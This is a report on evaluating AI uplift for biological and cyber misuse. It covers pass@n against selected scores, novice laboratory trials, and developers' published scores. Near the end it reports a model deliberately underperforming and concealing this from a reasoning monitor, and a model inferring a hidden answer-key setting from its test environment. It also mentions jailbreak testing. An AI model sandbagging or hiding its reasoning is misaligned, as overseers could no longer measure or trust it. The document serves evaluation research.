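| How the person chooses among 100 plans | Right plan works 30% of the time | Right plan works 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| At random (5% of choices are right) | 4% | 13% |
| With some expertise (50% are right) | 39% | 83% |
| As an oracle would | 65% | 99% |

Judgement matters more than manual skill in this example because it has more room to improve. Perfect manual skill would make a right plan work about three times as often, while perfect judgement would make the person twenty times as likely to choose a right plan. This changes as models improve, because once nearly every plan is right, success depends almost entirely on how well the person carries it out.

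### Novices choosing among models' answers

A majority vote can't choose among long plans that all differ, so a novice has to rely on his own judgement. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) shows how well that judgement works. The study gave eight sets of difficult biology tasks to 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. The tasks were "in silico", meaning they were done on a computer, with no laboratory work.

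Ten participants, from fields such as English and philosophy, answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. They alternated between tasks with language models and tasks with only the internet. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. They usually did one long coding task each, with or without models. The most complex tasks allowed up to 13 hours. Participants with model access could use several models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later in the study, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

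With models, the novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, an increase of about three and a half times. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, repeats the phrase, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer. On a test of troubleshooting in virology, novices with models scored 27.7%, against 5.1% for novices with only the internet and 22.2% for experts. The experts had no models and only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

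For choosing among attempts, the most useful comparison is between novices with models and models answering alone.

| Test | Novices with models | Models alone | Experts without models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 49.2% | 32.5% |
| LAB-Bench | 42.2% | 60.5% | not given |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 41.1% (average model) | 31.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | 21.1% (best model) | not given |

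On the first two tests, novices would have done much better by copying the right model's answers. The 49.2% and 60.5% seem to be the scores of the strongest model on each test, so novices may have lost points by relying on a weaker one. But they also had to choose a model without an answer key. About 83% of the participants with models tried to verify what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing different models' answers. Those who deferred more to the models tended to do better, which suggests that novices who used their own judgement often replaced right answers with wrong ones.

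Humanity's Last Exam was the main exception, but it is weak evidence that novices can add something. A few participants had found questions from that test posted in full online, and the researchers stopped collecting data for it early.

The novices also had a poor sense of when they were right. Participants with models scored about 45% on average on answers they said they were 100% confident in. On a test, trusting a model that is right half the time is still the best policy for a novice who is right less often, but in a laboratory, a confident mistake can use up one of very few trials.

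Defenders could exploit this weakness by having a model give false answers. Zhang and colleagues observe that a plausible but misleading answer may deter a malicious user better than a refusal, because after a refusal he knows to look elsewhere. If false plans halved the share of correct plans in the earlier example to 2.5%, pass@100 would still be 92%, but the chance of success in three trials would fall from 4% to 2%. False plans would do little to stop someone who could recognise a correct one, and they could mislead legitimate researchers whom a model mistook for attackers.

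The same gap between writing a plan and judging it affects trials in which experts mark the plans. Último Segundo's *Anthropic bloqueia tentativas de criar armas biológicas com IA* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic gave participants up to two days to write a hypothetical plan for obtaining biological weapons. Those who used Claude 4 models without the usual safeguards scored higher than those with only the internet, and made fewer errors that the expert graders considered important. The participants presumably couldn't see the remaining errors that the graders found, or they would have corrected them. In an earlier experiment, from 2024, Anthropic had participants carry out basic laboratory procedures and found no evidence that Claude improved their performance.

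### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial of novices doing physical laboratory work, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety filters switched off.

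The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Each worked alone on five tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. The researchers set the goals but didn't say which methods or materials to use. Participants could try each task as often as time allowed.

Three of the tasks formed the core sequence. Four of the 77 participants with models completed it (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without models (6.6%). The difference is far too small to show that models helped or hindered.

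Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to language models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95% interval, 0.74 to 2.62, includes a moderate decrease, no effect and more than a doubling. The estimated probability that access improved the chance of success was 85.5%. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few participants had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

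The clearest benefit was in growing cells, where 68.8% of participants with models succeeded, against 55.3% of those without. Those with models succeeded about six days earlier and needed fewer attempts. In the later tasks, the researchers tracked 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the group with models reached the step. Faster progress gives someone with limited time more attempts, even if each attempt is no more likely to succeed.

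The trial was too small to rule out a useful benefit. The researchers had planned for success rates on the core sequence of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Forecasters also overestimated success rates. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. According to Hong and colleagues, the forecasts were 12% without models and 27% with them.

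The conditions were generous. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory, didn't have to buy anything and had no reason to hide. For one task, they could send samples away for analysis and have the results within a day. Even so, only nine of the 153 completed the core sequence, and they did its parts as separate exercises. A real attacker would also have to obtain equipment. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) quotes virologists who call it "difficult to acquire without being noticed".

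An attacker might also be more determined than a paid volunteer and work for longer than eight weeks. A co-author of the trial, writing for METR (2026), adds that many participants may have been slow to learn how to use the models well. For example, 40% of those with access to models never uploaded a photograph, which a model might have used to identify a problem. But participants who used the models more didn't do better at growing cells.

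### Was it the plan or the hands?

Novices who failed one of the trial's laboratory tasks often seem to have failed for reasons other than lack of practice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and colleagues at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND reviewed the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. The task was to join pieces of DNA into two specified products. Participants first had to choose the right pieces and a suitable method, which they could do entirely on a computer.

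Of the 77 participants with models, 60 requested materials. The original study had counted 56 of those 60 as requesting the right ones. Since only 12 made the correct products, 44 people appeared to have had a good plan but failed to carry it out.

But many had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of which were right. The notebooks showed that in their last attempt, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination, and another four used the right pieces with the wrong method. That left 29 with a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded, a rate of 41% rather than the 21% implied by the original count.

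In the noisy-trial formula, q was about 48% and r about 41%. If all 60 had started with a workable plan and succeeded at rate r, about 25 would have made the products instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, since people who found the right plan may also have been better at laboratory work. It also describes the result after many attempts, not the chance of success in a single trial. Still, bad advice seems to have hurt results on this task at least as much as poor laboratory skills did.

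The participants often didn't notice the mistakes in the models' answers. Hong and colleagues report that the models frequently suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials. Participants with models made their first requests sooner than those without, but were no more likely to ask for the right things. Their confidence that the models had helped fell between the second week and the eighth, while people without models became more convinced that a model would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model.

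Rodriguez and colleagues say that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered most, and cope better with badly written questions. If that is right, q has risen since the trial, and the 5.2% is a poor estimate of what novices could do today. A new trial might still not find a large benefit on the core sequence, because improved written advice may do little for the tasks where manual work was the main obstacle.

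### The argument about tacit knowledge

*Tacit knowledge* is know-how that people gain by practice and find hard to put into words. Sceptics argue that the need for it protects the world from novices with good instructions. Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar of weapons programmes at George Mason University, makes this case in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. She argues that a written protocol records only part of what its writers knew and has to be adapted to the equipment, the materials and even the water at a new site.

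Her main example is a Soviet weapon that one institute designed and a plant in Kazakhstan had to produce. The plant had extensive written protocols and samples, but took five years to succeed. Its staff couldn't fill the gaps in their knowledge until the designers came to work beside them, and adapting the process to the site took three years of experiments. The staff were professionals with state funding and documents known to be correct. In the formula's terms, q was close to 100%, but r stayed very low for years.

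Ouagrham-Gormley also argues that AI can't simply fill these gaps, because a user without relevant knowledge can't tell whether its advice is right. An expert can judge the advice better but still has to test it. Some know-how belongs to a team and disappears when the team breaks up. Producing a biological agent is only one part of making a weapon, so a test that covers only the first stage gives little evidence about the rest.

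In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) reply that the term "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills that differ greatly in difficulty. They and their colleagues at SecureBio estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it. Learning to follow a whole protocol reliably, or to recognise common failures, takes weeks to months by their estimate. Learning to adapt a protocol to local conditions, or to diagnose a failure that no document describes, can take years. They accept that this kind of expert judgement is a real barrier to novices, but argue that the simplest routes to harm don't require it.

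The laboratory trial offers some support to both sides. Growing cells was supposed to be hard to learn without a teacher, yet more than half of the participants who had only the internet managed it. However, very few completed all three core tasks, and the Soviet plant shows that even trained staff can fail to adapt a process. The dispute is therefore about whether novices can work out why something failed, more than whether they can learn the manual skills.

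Models might now be able to explain failed experiments to novices. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the newer model scored higher than any human expert on all four of its knowledge tests. These results weaken the claim that only experience lets someone explain a failure. But experts wrote the questions and included the details that mattered. A novice has to notice those details himself, and he may leave out the one that explains the failure when he describes his experiment to a model.

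Harmless intermediate results can also make trials less noisy, for the same reason that seeing each stage succeed helps a cyberattacker. A person can measure his own skill on an exercise that is known to work. If an untested plan has a 5% chance of being right, and he can carry out a right plan successfully 90% of the time instead of 30%, a failure lowers that chance to 0.5%, so he can discard the plan with some confidence. In the trial, participants could see whether their cells were growing, and the models helped most with that task. But these checks cover only some parts of the work, and the rest still requires slow and conspicuous trials.

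Ho and Berg find the sceptics' objections reasonable but not decisive. They note that expert virologists don't seem to consider manual know-how much more important than the other obstacles, and that many people already have access to laboratories. They conclude that existing tests make AI-assisted attacks by amateurs plausible but don't show that such attacks are possible.

### Which actors come near the oracle score

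An actor comes close to the oracle score if they can recognise good plans, carry them out, and try enough of them. The placements in the table are rough estimates based on the evidence above, since nobody has measured these scores directly.

| Actor | Judging plans | Carrying them out | Trials | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone novice | Poor, and overconfident | Basic skills within weeks | Few | Often below pass@1 |
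| Person with basic university training | Can reject some bad plans | Some practice | Few | Around pass@1, perhaps above it |
| Specialist with a laboratory | Good, except for unfamiliar failures | Good | Limited by time and the risk of discovery | Between pass@1 and pass@n |
| State programme | Teams of specialists | Good, but slow to adapt to new sites | Many, over years | Closest to pass@n |

The second row matters because developers often set their danger thresholds for people with a basic technical background. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that such people may gain more from models than complete novices do, because they can ask more precise questions and evaluate the answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior biology experience changed how much participants benefited, but they could test this only on the cell-growing task, and nearly all their participants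 were beginners.

Specialists can use a model's rare successes because they can recognise many of them. SecureBio's experts found that GPT-5.6 Sol gave them "meaningful expert uplift" on tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses, although they still had to make up for weaknesses in its judgement. Suppose a specialist picks a right plan half the time and carries it out successfully 90% of the time. He has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in five trials. A novice who picks at random from plans that are 5% right, and carries out the right ones successfully 30% of the time, needs about 200 trials to reach the same chance.

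A state programme could run 200 trials, and it can also employ specialists who make most of them unnecessary. A state is also harder to stop. According to a policy analysis summarised in ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), governments may be able to block a lone attacker by cutting off information and materials, but they mostly have to deter a state. Secrecy still slows a state down. Ouagrham-Gormley notes that covert programmes tend to organise their work in ways that make learning harder, and her Soviet example shows that even a programme with a large budget can take a long time to produce a result.

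An actor near the oracle score doesn't necessarily gain the most from AI. A state with good scientists could do much of the work without a model, so it gains less from one. enikos.gr's *New York Times* report, from September 2026, says that some of the requests Anthropic received about pathogens seem to have come from state laboratories, which at least suggests interest. In the same report, the Stanford biologist Drew Endy calls the net effect of today's chatbots on biological risk relatively limited, though he expects models built specifically for biology could change this.

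### What nobody has tested with the models of 2026

Four new frontier models came out during the trial by Hong and colleagues, which ended in August 2025. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described laboratory trials with more advanced models as future work. The evidence on newer models comes from written questions, computer tasks and experts' impressions. SecureBio's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, doesn't include an experiment in which people used the model's advice in a laboratory.

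Trials with specialists are also missing, although specialists are better able to use a model's rare successes. Specialists are harder to recruit than novices, and success is harder to define in original research than in a known procedure. The METR post calls for work on specialist trials to begin now, and for laboratory trials of some kind about every six months. It says the 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, comparable to the cost of a leading biology benchmark, and that finding people who can run such trials well is a bigger obstacle than money.

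Neither the novice study nor the laboratory trial measured the verifier gap. Researchers could measure it by having a model write many plans for a harmless task and having experts or a laboratory establish which ones work. Novices, graduates and specialists would then choose from the same set, which would give q for each group. Having a second group carry out plans already known to work would give r.

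There is even less evidence about chemical weapons. The studies of novices described here all tested biology, and the chemistry questions that Ho and Berg discuss are multiple-choice. The formula for noisy trials also applies to chemistry, but q and r may be quite different, so the biological results can't be assumed to hold there.

New evidence may come from Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab, which Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* describes as the first of its kind. One of the lab's two aims is to ensure that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon. It has £100 million from the government and commitments of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic.

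## Estimating and reporting what a given user or attacker can reach

Having people with different skills choose from the same set of attempts also works for tasks other than laboratory plans, as long as the evaluator keeps every attempt and can find out which are correct.

### The procedure

1. Name the actor. Write down his training, his money, the time he has and the people he can ask. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, give an example specific enough to use: a small group with about $15,000 whose members have at most an undergraduate science degree.
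2. List the checks he could apply to an attempt, with the price, delay and error rates of each. A language model's opinion costs cents and takes seconds. A laboratory trial may cost thousands of dollars, take a month and give an unclear answer.
3. Run the model n times on each task and store every attempt with its cost, the prompt, the settings and the exact model version. Choose n at least as large as the number of attempts the actor could afford to generate. If he would rewrite the prompt after a failure, store some attempts made that way too, because identical prompts can understate what he would get.
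4. Grade all the attempts with a better check than the actor has, and have someone read a sample of those that passed.
5. Have the actor, or someone standing in for him, put the attempts in the order in which he would try them. He must not see the grades. Then note the position of the first correct attempt on each task.
6. Add his test budget. If he can try m attempts and each trial is conclusive, he solves every task whose first correct attempt is among his first m. With m = 1, this gives the selected score, and if he can try all n, it gives pass@n. Noisy trials, or failures that can end the project, call for the corrections used for laboratory work and live computer systems.
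7. Report pass@1, the selected score, the score with his full test budget, pass@n and the cost per success, each with n and a margin of uncertainty.

One blind ranking therefore gives the actor's score for every test budget. Because the attempts are stored, an evaluator can also repeat steps 5 to 7 for another actor, or for a verifier released later, without running the model again.

### One set of attempts, two users

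Suppose a model proposes repairs for 100 faults in the control software of packaging machines. It makes 20 attempts per fault at $2 each, so the 2,000 attempts cost $4,000. The evaluator tries every repair on real machines. For each of 25 faults, 16 of the 20 repairs work. For each of another 30 faults, 4 work, and for each of another 20, one works. For the last 25 faults, none work. Pass@1 is 27% and pass@20 is 75%.

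One user operates such a machine in a small factory. He can't read code, so he asks a language model to rank the repairs, and he can stop production for two trials per fault. The other is an engineer with a simulator. She runs all 20 repairs through a test suite that accepts 90% of the correct ones and 5% of the wrong ones. She then tries up to five of the accepted repairs, in random order, on a spare machine.

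| | Operator | Engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Check before a trial | Language model's ranking | Test suite in a simulator |
| Price of that check, per fault | $1 | $10 |
| Price of one trial | $500 | $50 |
| Faults repaired with one trial each | 34% | 62% |
| Faults repaired with the full test budget | 42% | 73% |
| Trials used on the 100 faults | 166 | 114 |
| Cost per repaired fault | about $2,070 | about $147 |

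With the same model and the same pass@20, the operator fixes 42% of the faults and the engineer fixes 73%. The engineer comes within two points of the oracle score because her tests leave so few wrong repairs that five trials are nearly always enough. The operator gains little from the ranking, since two repairs picked at random would have fixed 37% of the faults.

Most of his spending goes to trials. They cost him $83,000, compared with $4,000 for attempts and $100 for rankings, so making the attempts cheaper would hardly help him. An attacker would also have to account for the risk of discovery in each trial.

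With 100 faults, the 95% interval is 33% to 52% for the operator's score and 64% to 81% for the engineer's. These ranges allow for another 100 faults being easier or harder. Since both users face the same attempts, the evaluator can also compare them fault by fault. If the engineer repairs 32 faults that the operator can't, and the operator repairs one that the engineer can't, the difference between their scores depends little on how difficult this set of faults was.

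### What developers publish

Published cyber scores use very different numbers of attempts. Wei and colleagues list 3 attempts for the benchmark Cybench, 10 for the joint government test of o1, 12 for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and 30 for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A model that solves a challenge in 5% of attempts would score 14% on it with 3 attempts, 46% with 12 and 79% with 30. The published scores can't be compared unless the developers also publish pass@1 or the whole curve of score against attempts.

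OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card* (April 2025) reports pass@12 for capture-the-flag challenges, calculated from 16 runs of each challenge. By this measure, o3 solved 89% of the high school challenges, 68% of the college challenges and 59% of the professional ones. OpenAI compared these scores with the thresholds in its safety framework. The description of the test doesn't explain why OpenAI chose 12.

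Under the usual formula, one success in 16 runs gives a challenge 75% of the credit, and two successes give it 95%. A model could therefore score 59% by succeeding in only 5% of its single attempts, or by solving the same 59% of the challenges on every attempt. The card also says the score is taken "over the best set of rollouts". If that means the best 12 of the 16 runs, a single success would give full credit, and the figure would be pass@16.

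In the same card, OpenAI tested models on a simulated company network and used pass@12 when the model worked alone or with hints, but pass@1 when it received part of the solution as code. No model broke into the simulated online shop in 30 runs, either alone or with hints. By themselves, those 30 failures are weak evidence, because they are compatible with a success rate of up to 9.5% per attempt, which would give a pass@12 of up to 70%. OpenAI's record of intermediate steps is more informative, because it shows that models working alone did not get very far.

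Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, come closer to the full procedure. They tested gpt-oss before OpenAI released it for anyone to download and modify. They assumed an attacker who is technically skilled and can spend millions of dollars on computing, but can't build such a model from scratch. They retrained gpt-oss as such an attacker might, to stop it refusing requests and to improve its biology and hacking skills.

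On multiple-choice biology questions, they tried a majority vote, and larger votes did not improve the score. On professional capture-the-flag challenges, they plotted pass@k and extended the curve with the formula

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

where p is the success rate of one attempt and α allows for attempts that tend to fail together. They estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to reach 75%. The estimate is rough, as they acknowledge, and it uses a single p for challenges of very different difficulty.

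They also say which attackers could make that many attempts. They argue that someone with ample resources who searches published source code for weaknesses might manage 367 tries, but that the number would probably deter anyone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system. Readers therefore know which attackers' success the score describes, which they couldn't learn from pass@12 alone.

Wallace and colleagues also tested a selector that the attacker could run. At each step, the model proposed several next actions and chose one itself. This added no more than four percentage points.

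Different tests may call for different scores. The Future of Life Institute's review lists a developer that reported pass@12 for cyber challenges, often pass@1 for tests of AI self-improvement, and consensus@32 for multiple-choice questions on biological risk. Whatever the developer's reasons, a vote suits the biology questions better than pass@12, because lucky guesses would inflate pass@12 on multiple-choice questions but not on cyber challenges where the answer is a long random flag.

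By September 2026, OpenAI had retired its capture-the-flag test because scores were too close to the maximum. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) instead uses several newer tests, including ExploitBench, in which a model tries to exploit 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model makes five attempts at each flaw, and a grading program checks for 16 capabilities, ranging from reaching the faulty code to running any program the attacker chooses. The model earns full credit for a flaw if any attempt reaches that last stage. Otherwise, it earns credit for every capability that appears in at least one attempt. OpenAI says it scores the test this way to follow the benchmark's intended scoring.

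Pooling results across attempts can give a higher score than even an oracle gets. Suppose one attempt shows capabilities 1 to 6 and another shows 5 to 9. An oracle that picks the best attempt gets six, but the pooled score is nine. A real attacker would have to combine the two attempts himself. Astra scored 100%, so pooling could not raise its score further, but it is unclear from the score whether Astra succeeded in one of five attempts or in all five. OpenAI also warns that Astra's knowledge of old flaws may have inflated the result.

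noze's *GPT-6 Astra* gives both ends of the range for SRE-Bench, another of the tests. Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks on its first attempt and 99.2% within four attempts, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% and 68.7%. A user of Astra who couldn't check the answers would score about 11 points lower than an oracle.

Average success rates can reveal a weakness that a best-of-n score would hide. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports average success rates of 100% on simulated network attacks, 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and 52% on evading detection. If every evasion challenge had a success rate of 52%, the best-of-five score would be 97%. But an intruder who is detected may not get another attempt.

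Models often refuse biology questions, which hides what they know. OpenAI therefore also calculates a score that counts every refusal as a success, which it calls a conservative upper bound. On 60 multiple-choice questions about practical know-how, this raises Astra's score from 63% to 90%, above the 80% threshold taken from experts' most common answers. SecureBio, which also tested Astra, excludes refused questions instead. That method would give a score of about 86%, also above the threshold.

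The card comes closest to step 6 in its tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model past its safety training. OpenAI plots the result against the number of attacks an attacker can make, and the model passes only if it resists all of them. A similar plot for dangerous capabilities, with one curve for the oracle and one for each named actor, would let readers look up the result at the test budget they consider realistic.

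### Pass@n as a safety figure

The strongest reason to base safety decisions on pass@n is that underestimating a model can do more harm than overestimating it. Overestimating may delay a useful product or restrict it needlessly, but underestimating may lead to the release of a model that helps to kill people, and a model available for download cannot be recalled. McCaslin and colleagues argue that maximum scores may deserve extra weight because a single dangerous answer could do serious harm, and because the maximum may indicate what the model will do regularly once people build better tools around it.

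Verifiers also improve after a model's release. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* explains that a test can set an upper limit on misuse only if the evaluators are at least as dangerous as the attackers they stand in for. A hundred full-time contractors may well outmatch all the lone terrorists who might use a model. But if the model is public, its users will benefit from later research, and no developer can assemble a team to stand in for the whole research community.

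No later verifier can select better from the stored attempts than an oracle, so pass@n stays valid when a score that depends on a particular verifier goes out of date.

An attacker may also hire someone who can judge the attempts. In the factory example, suppose a firm with a simulator offered to test the operator's repairs for $300 per fault. With the same two trials, he would repair about 71% of the faults instead of 42%, and his cost per repair would fall from about $2,070 to about $1,250. An evaluator who considered only his inability to read code would badly underestimate his results. Hired help is harder for a terrorist to get, because the expert may refuse, cheat him or go to the police, but evaluators who rely on this difficulty should state that in their safety assessment.

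METR's point that users of a widely deployed model will try many approaches also favours pass@n.

The main objection is that a model's pass@n score can cross a threshold that nobody using the model could reach in practice. If one plan in a hundred is right and no user can tell which, the pass@100 score may look alarming although the danger is small. Unnecessary safeguards then block legitimate researchers, and people may stop taking the thresholds seriously. Comparing pass@n with expert scores can also be unfair. If each expert gave one answer per question, the model should also get one, or the experts should get as many tries as the model.

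Pass@n also doesn't show which check matters. In the factory example, a reader can't tell from the 75% that a simulator accounts for most of the difference between the two users. For a dangerous task, a government would most want to know this, because it could then restrict access to the check or monitor who uses it. Two models with the same pass@n may need quite different precautions if one produces computer attacks, which an attacker can test by running them, and the other produces laboratory plans.

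Pass@n is also not a true upper limit on what an attacker can reach. It limits what a selector can do with n attempts, but an attacker may make more attempts, write better prompts or retrain the model. It also underestimates the model's ability if the model deliberately does badly, and more attempts don't correct for this if the model holds back every time. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told Astra to hide this, a monitor that read its reasoning caught less than 11% of the answers Astra had deliberately got wrong.

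These arguments support using pass@n to rule a danger out. If the score stays low with strong prompting and more attempts than the attacker could make, a better selector can't help him, so the evaluator doesn't need to study how well he chooses among attempts. A high score doesn't show whether the attacker could pick out a successful attempt, so the evaluator should then measure a selected score.

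Redwood Research's principle suggests that, to do that cautiously, the person ranking the attempts should be somewhat more skilled than the actor. A graduate could rank them in place of a novice, or a specialist in place of a graduate. The resulting score will be lower than the oracle score but still err on the side of safety. Redwood Research recommends repeating tests as conditions change, which works while the model remains on its developer's servers. Before publishing a model for download, the developer has to forecast how users will get better at checking the model's attempts, or use pass@n instead.

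### What STREAM asks for

STREAM contains 28 criteria for reports on chemical and biological benchmarks, and McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts when writing it. A report earns one point, half a point or nothing on each criterion. The points measure how clearly a developer describes a test, so a report on a badly designed test can score well, and a good score doesn't mean the model is safe.

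Several criteria correspond to steps of the procedure. A report should:

- describe the type of actor, how he might misuse the model, and which capability the test measures
- say which scores would show that a dangerous capability is present or absent, and whether the developer set these limits before the test
- describe the prompts, tools and sampling strategy, including any use of best-of-n, and for full credit the temperature and the limits on computing
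- give the most suitable summary scores, usually the mean and the maximum, with a reason for the choice
- give a measure of uncertainty and the number of runs
- describe the human comparison group and how its test differed from the model's.

Developers may keep dangerous details out of the public report if they show them to an independent body that confirms this in the report.

The standard would have exposed several ambiguities in the published scores, such as the unexplained choice of pass@12. But none of its criteria covers who could pick out the best attempt outside the test. In its example of a good elicitation description, the evaluators generated five answers per question and kept the highest-scoring one. This is oracle selection, and a developer could copy the description and earn full credit without saying so.

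STREAM also lets developers leave out the number of runs for a best-of-n score, on the grounds that n already implies it. The o3 card is a counterexample, since its pass@12 score came from 16 runs.

An invented table of results in McCaslin and colleagues lists a mean of 52.6% over five runs and a best-of-five score of 63.7%. The best-of-five test also had a larger computing limit, so a reader can't tell how much of the 11-point difference is due to selection. If the developer's threshold for concern were 60%, the two scores would fall on opposite sides of it, and the effect of selection would be the most important thing to know. Reporting pass@1 and pass@5 from the same attempts would show that effect without extra runs.

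### Errors and their signs

| Error | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator tuned the selector on the answer key | Its score drops on new tasks | Tune it on one set of tasks and test it on another |
| The questions are easy to guess | Random guessing gets a similar pass@n | Use open questions, or report a vote and pass@1 |
| n is too small for a cheap task | The score is still rising at the last attempt, and the actor could pay for more | Run more attempts, or state the upper limit that the failures allow |
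| The report presents a vote as the model's maximum | Pass@n from the same attempts is much higher | Report both, and name the actor each one fits |

An evaluator can tune on the answer key without intending to. One who tries ten judging prompts and publishes the best result has used the grades to choose the selector. The key can also leak to the model. In one of OpenAI's protein tests, each task offered five candidates, and the fact that exactly one was right was supposed to be hidden from the model. Some earlier versions of the model inferred it from a setting in the test environment whose name included "single_true". OpenAI found this by reading transcripts and retired the test partly because of it.

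The gpt-oss study shows how easily a voting score can be mistaken for the best performance someone can reach. Wallace and colleagues conclude from the flat curve that voting does not effectively draw out more ability on these questions. That is correct for someone who must settle on one answer, but someone who could test the two most common answers might still do better, as on GSM8K.

Confidence intervals can also mislead. In the o3 card, OpenAI calculated them for pass@1 by repeatedly resampling the attempts at each problem. The card warns that this can make the intervals too narrow, because it ignores most of the variation between problems. If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, every resample contains only failures, and the success rate seems to be exactly zero, although the true rate could be as high as 17%.

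Redrawing attempts causes a different problem for pass@12. If only one of a task's 12 attempts succeeded, 35% of the redraws will miss it, so the interval extends too far below the score. Wallace and colleagues used this method for their cyber results and note that it can skew the intervals. Their "95%" intervals also run from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which makes them 90% intervals. Redrawing whole tasks, each with all its attempts and its ranking, keeps the successes within each task and captures the variation between tasks, but it can't make up for having too few tasks.
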